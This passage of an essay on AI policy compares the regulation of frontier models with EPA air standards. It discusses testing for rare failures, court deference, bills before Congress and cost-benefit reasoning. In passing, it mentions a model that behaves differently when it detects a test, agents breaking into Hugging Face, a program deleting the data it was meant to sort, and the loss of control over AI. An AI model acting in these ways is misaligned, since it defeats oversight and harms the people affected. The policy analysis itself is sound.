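A regulator would also have to decide what to compare a model with. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many developers now consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, but they choose different baselines. If the baseline is the previous model, small increases can build up unnoticed. If each of ten successive models raises the risk by 50% and passes because the increase looks modest, the tenth carries about 58 times the original risk.

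### Harms that happen once

Fine particles contribute to deaths every day, which gives researchers millions of records to compare. A catastrophe may happen once or never, and a long run without one is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below a tolerated limit, a tester needs a number of failure-free trials equal to about 3 divided by that limit. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) uses this arithmetic for self-driving cars. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials, or about 300,000 with a tenfold margin of safety.

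Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the public has used 30 frontier models for a year each without a catastrophe. The same rule shows only that the yearly risk per model is below about 10 percent. This limit also assumes that the next model is no more dangerous than the last 30, which is the point in dispute.

Testing can do more for failures that occur often. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop testing, based on an upper bound on the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. In tests on records of real coding sessions, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring that bound below 10 percent.

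The guarantee requires testers to know how the test tasks differ from the tasks users will set. Li and colleagues add that the problem would be "hopeless" if the chance of failure could change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, because testers could then learn nothing about the future from past trials. Attackers who change tactics after a release could cause such a change, and so could a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

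EPA also has the advantage that it can revise its standards. It took 30 years to replace its weak 1978 lead standard, and the children who lost IQ points in the meantime didn't get them back, but the country could act on what it had learned. Whether the same is true for AI depends on the size of the disaster. A legislature could tighten the rules after a cyberattack that killed 60 people, which would count as a catastrophe under California law. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, they might have no chance to revise the rules. They would have to rely more on a margin of safety to prevent that kind of failure, and nobody knows how large that margin should be.

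### An AI statute in court

Suppose Congress told an agency to protect the public from catastrophe by setting whatever limits on frontier models its head judged requisite, with an adequate margin of safety. No court has ruled on such a statute, so anyone predicting how courts would rule on it has to infer from the air cases. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

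The bills under discussion take other approaches. Under Anthropic's draft, as CNA describes it, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would ask a federal judge to order the suspension. Requiring an imminent risk leaves little room for a margin of safety, as did the lead industry's argument that EPA could act only on effects known to be clearly harmful. The government would probably also get less deference than EPA does, because the judge would decide whether the risk was imminent.

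Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stricter bill that would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Developers of certain advanced models would need the department's approval before releasing them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill is still in committee.

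In an AI law, an express delegation like the one to the Administrator would matter a great deal, because without it judges would decide what margin is adequate. The law would also need an intelligible principle. The word "requisite" was enough for the air standards, but Scalia also relied on the Clean Air Act's limited set of pollutants and its requirement to use the latest science. An AI law that listed the harms it covered would therefore be legally safer than one that told an agency to prevent catastrophes in general.

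The ban on considering cost rests on the Clean Air Act's wording and history, so a Congress that wanted AI limits based on safety alone should say so. Otherwise the agency setting them would probably have to consider cost.

The agency would also need a record of evidence to support its limit. EPA works mainly from published studies that its opponents can read and challenge, while AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that developers publicise good results more than failures and report their tests in ways that are hard to compare. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites 233 documented AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and calls such figures severe underestimates. OpenAI told European regulators about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*,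 but state laws in the United States may be poorly suited to similar events. Without the power to demand test results and incident reports, the agency would have to defend its limit with whatever companies chose to publish.

An expert committee like CASAC would help, but it would struggle to separate science from policy, and that distinction decided how much CASAC's advice counted in the ozone cases. Whether volunteers cough at 72 ppb of ozone is a scientific question that an experiment can answer, but whether an AI model's risk of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 depends partly on assumptions that no experiment can check. An agency that rejected the committee's estimate could plausibly call the disagreement one of policy, and judges rarely overrule agencies on policy.

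*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk if current trends continued. Their examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A court would probably let an agency rely on such a survey, since the judges in the lead case declined to choose between two groups of experts. It would probably also let the next Administrator rely on more sceptical experts, if she explained why. When experts' estimates differ by a factor of thousands, a court this deferential could uphold either a ban on a model or its release.

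### Tests and incidents as something to stand below

An agency regulating AI could try EPA's method for fine particles, which sets the standard a little below the lowest average exposure in the key studies.

Suppose, with invented scores, that models scoring 60, 70 and 85 on a hacking test have each carried out a serious break-in. The agency could require strict safeguards for any model that scores above 55, justify that number with real events, and lower it if a weaker model broke in somewhere. The method would also give the agency a reason not to restrict every model. The agency would start from observations like the Hugging Face incident.

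Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, defends a more ambitious use of past events, which is to estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction. He divides this outcome into three steps, each with precedents. First, people build a system more capable than themselves, as they already have for chess. Second, the system pursues goals they didn't intend, as when a program told to sort data quickly deleted it all. Third, the system displaces humans, as humans have displaced many less capable species. An expert can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the three estimates.

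This answers the claim that experts invent their estimates from nothing, but it doesn't make the estimates precise. If each of the three probabilities could be ten times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. The precedents are also loose, since a machine beating people at chess is little guide to how soon one will surpass them at everything else.

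The first argument against copying EPA's method is that its studies measure deaths, the harm the standard is supposed to limit, while a hacking score measures an ability. Even a break-in is a far smaller harm than the catastrophe in the imagined statute. The agency would need to know how scores and break-ins relate to catastrophe, which nobody has measured. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists as a question for future research which lesser incidents are warnings of worse ones, and how far anyone can extrapolate from them. Averages are little help, because a few extreme attacks may account for much of the expected damage.

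The agency also can't use this method to set a limit until a model has caused a catastrophe, because until then there is no lowest harmful score to set the limit below. EPA doesn't have this problem, because people were already breathing the air that its studies found harmful.

The method therefore looks reasonable for cyberattacks, which are common enough to count and vary in size, though an agency could still learn little from it about the very largest attacks. It looks unsuitable for engineered pandemics and loss of control, because the harm an agency would be waiting to observe is the event it is supposed to prevent.

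### Precaution, cost and benefit

Tokson recommends that regulators use maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The newsletter AI Snake Oil argues that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson replies that governments already regulate climate change and pandemics without precise probabilities. He adds that most AI experts in one survey put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more.

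*‘We simply do not know’*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, examines when it makes sense to use maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Sunstein doubts that anyone can say whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10 percent or 60. But he shows that maximin can give foolish results. Suppose a new technology will at best bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst lose $10 million. Under maximin, it would be banned, because the worst outcome of a ban is better than losing $10 million. A society that spent heavily to eliminate every conceivable catastrophe could also run out of money for dangers that were nearly certain.

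Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people give up to avoid it. An official can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. For AI the answers conflict, because the worst case may be extinction and the benefits of the technology may be enormous. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes his view that in such cases "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense". This view supports a margin but doesn't specify its size, much as Congress in 1970 required a margin of safety from EPA without specifying how large it should be.

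Critics of precaution think this is too little guidance. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, objects that the precautionary principle makes comparing risks and benefits no more certain. John McGinnis, whom *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also quotes, sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now, because regulation would delay great benefits and regulators will know more later. His argument depends on regulators learning more before a disaster happens. EPA could measure the harm from pollution as it happened, so five more years of data helped it. AI regulators would gain little more than better tests from five years without a catastrophe.

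*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that comparing costs with benefits can favour precaution over waiting when AI systems are so closely connected to each other and to the rest of society that a failure could spread. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar result by ordinary economics. American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year.

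How much to spend also depends on how far spending reduces the risk. Jones multiplies three cautious figures: a risk of 1 percent, a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, and a fall of 0.01 percent in the risk for each 1 percent increase in spending. This gives a spending level of about 1.8 percent of national output. In his fuller model, spending at least 1 percent a year for a decade is worthwhile in most scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. The exceptions are scenarios in which the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending against catastrophes, including AI disasters.

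Jones starts from a 1 percent risk because surveys of AI researchers give higher figures, with a median of 5 or 10 percent depending on the question. At 1 in 1,000,000, the low end of the invented range, avoiding the risk would be worth only $10 per person. EPA could compare costs and benefits fairly well for fine particles, but the law forbids it from basing the standard on that comparison. An AI agency might be allowed to use such a comparison but lack a reliable probability of catastrophe to put into it.

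Jones also assumes that companies will build advanced AI, and asks how much to spend on making it safer. His answer is a good reason to pay for better tests and safeguards. Deciding whether to release a particular model is a different problem, because the model's benefits count too. In earlier work he found that if AI lengthened people's lives, fairly large risks of killing everyone could be worth taking. An agency that reasoned this way could approve a model that an agency following maximin would ban, even if both agreed on the risk.
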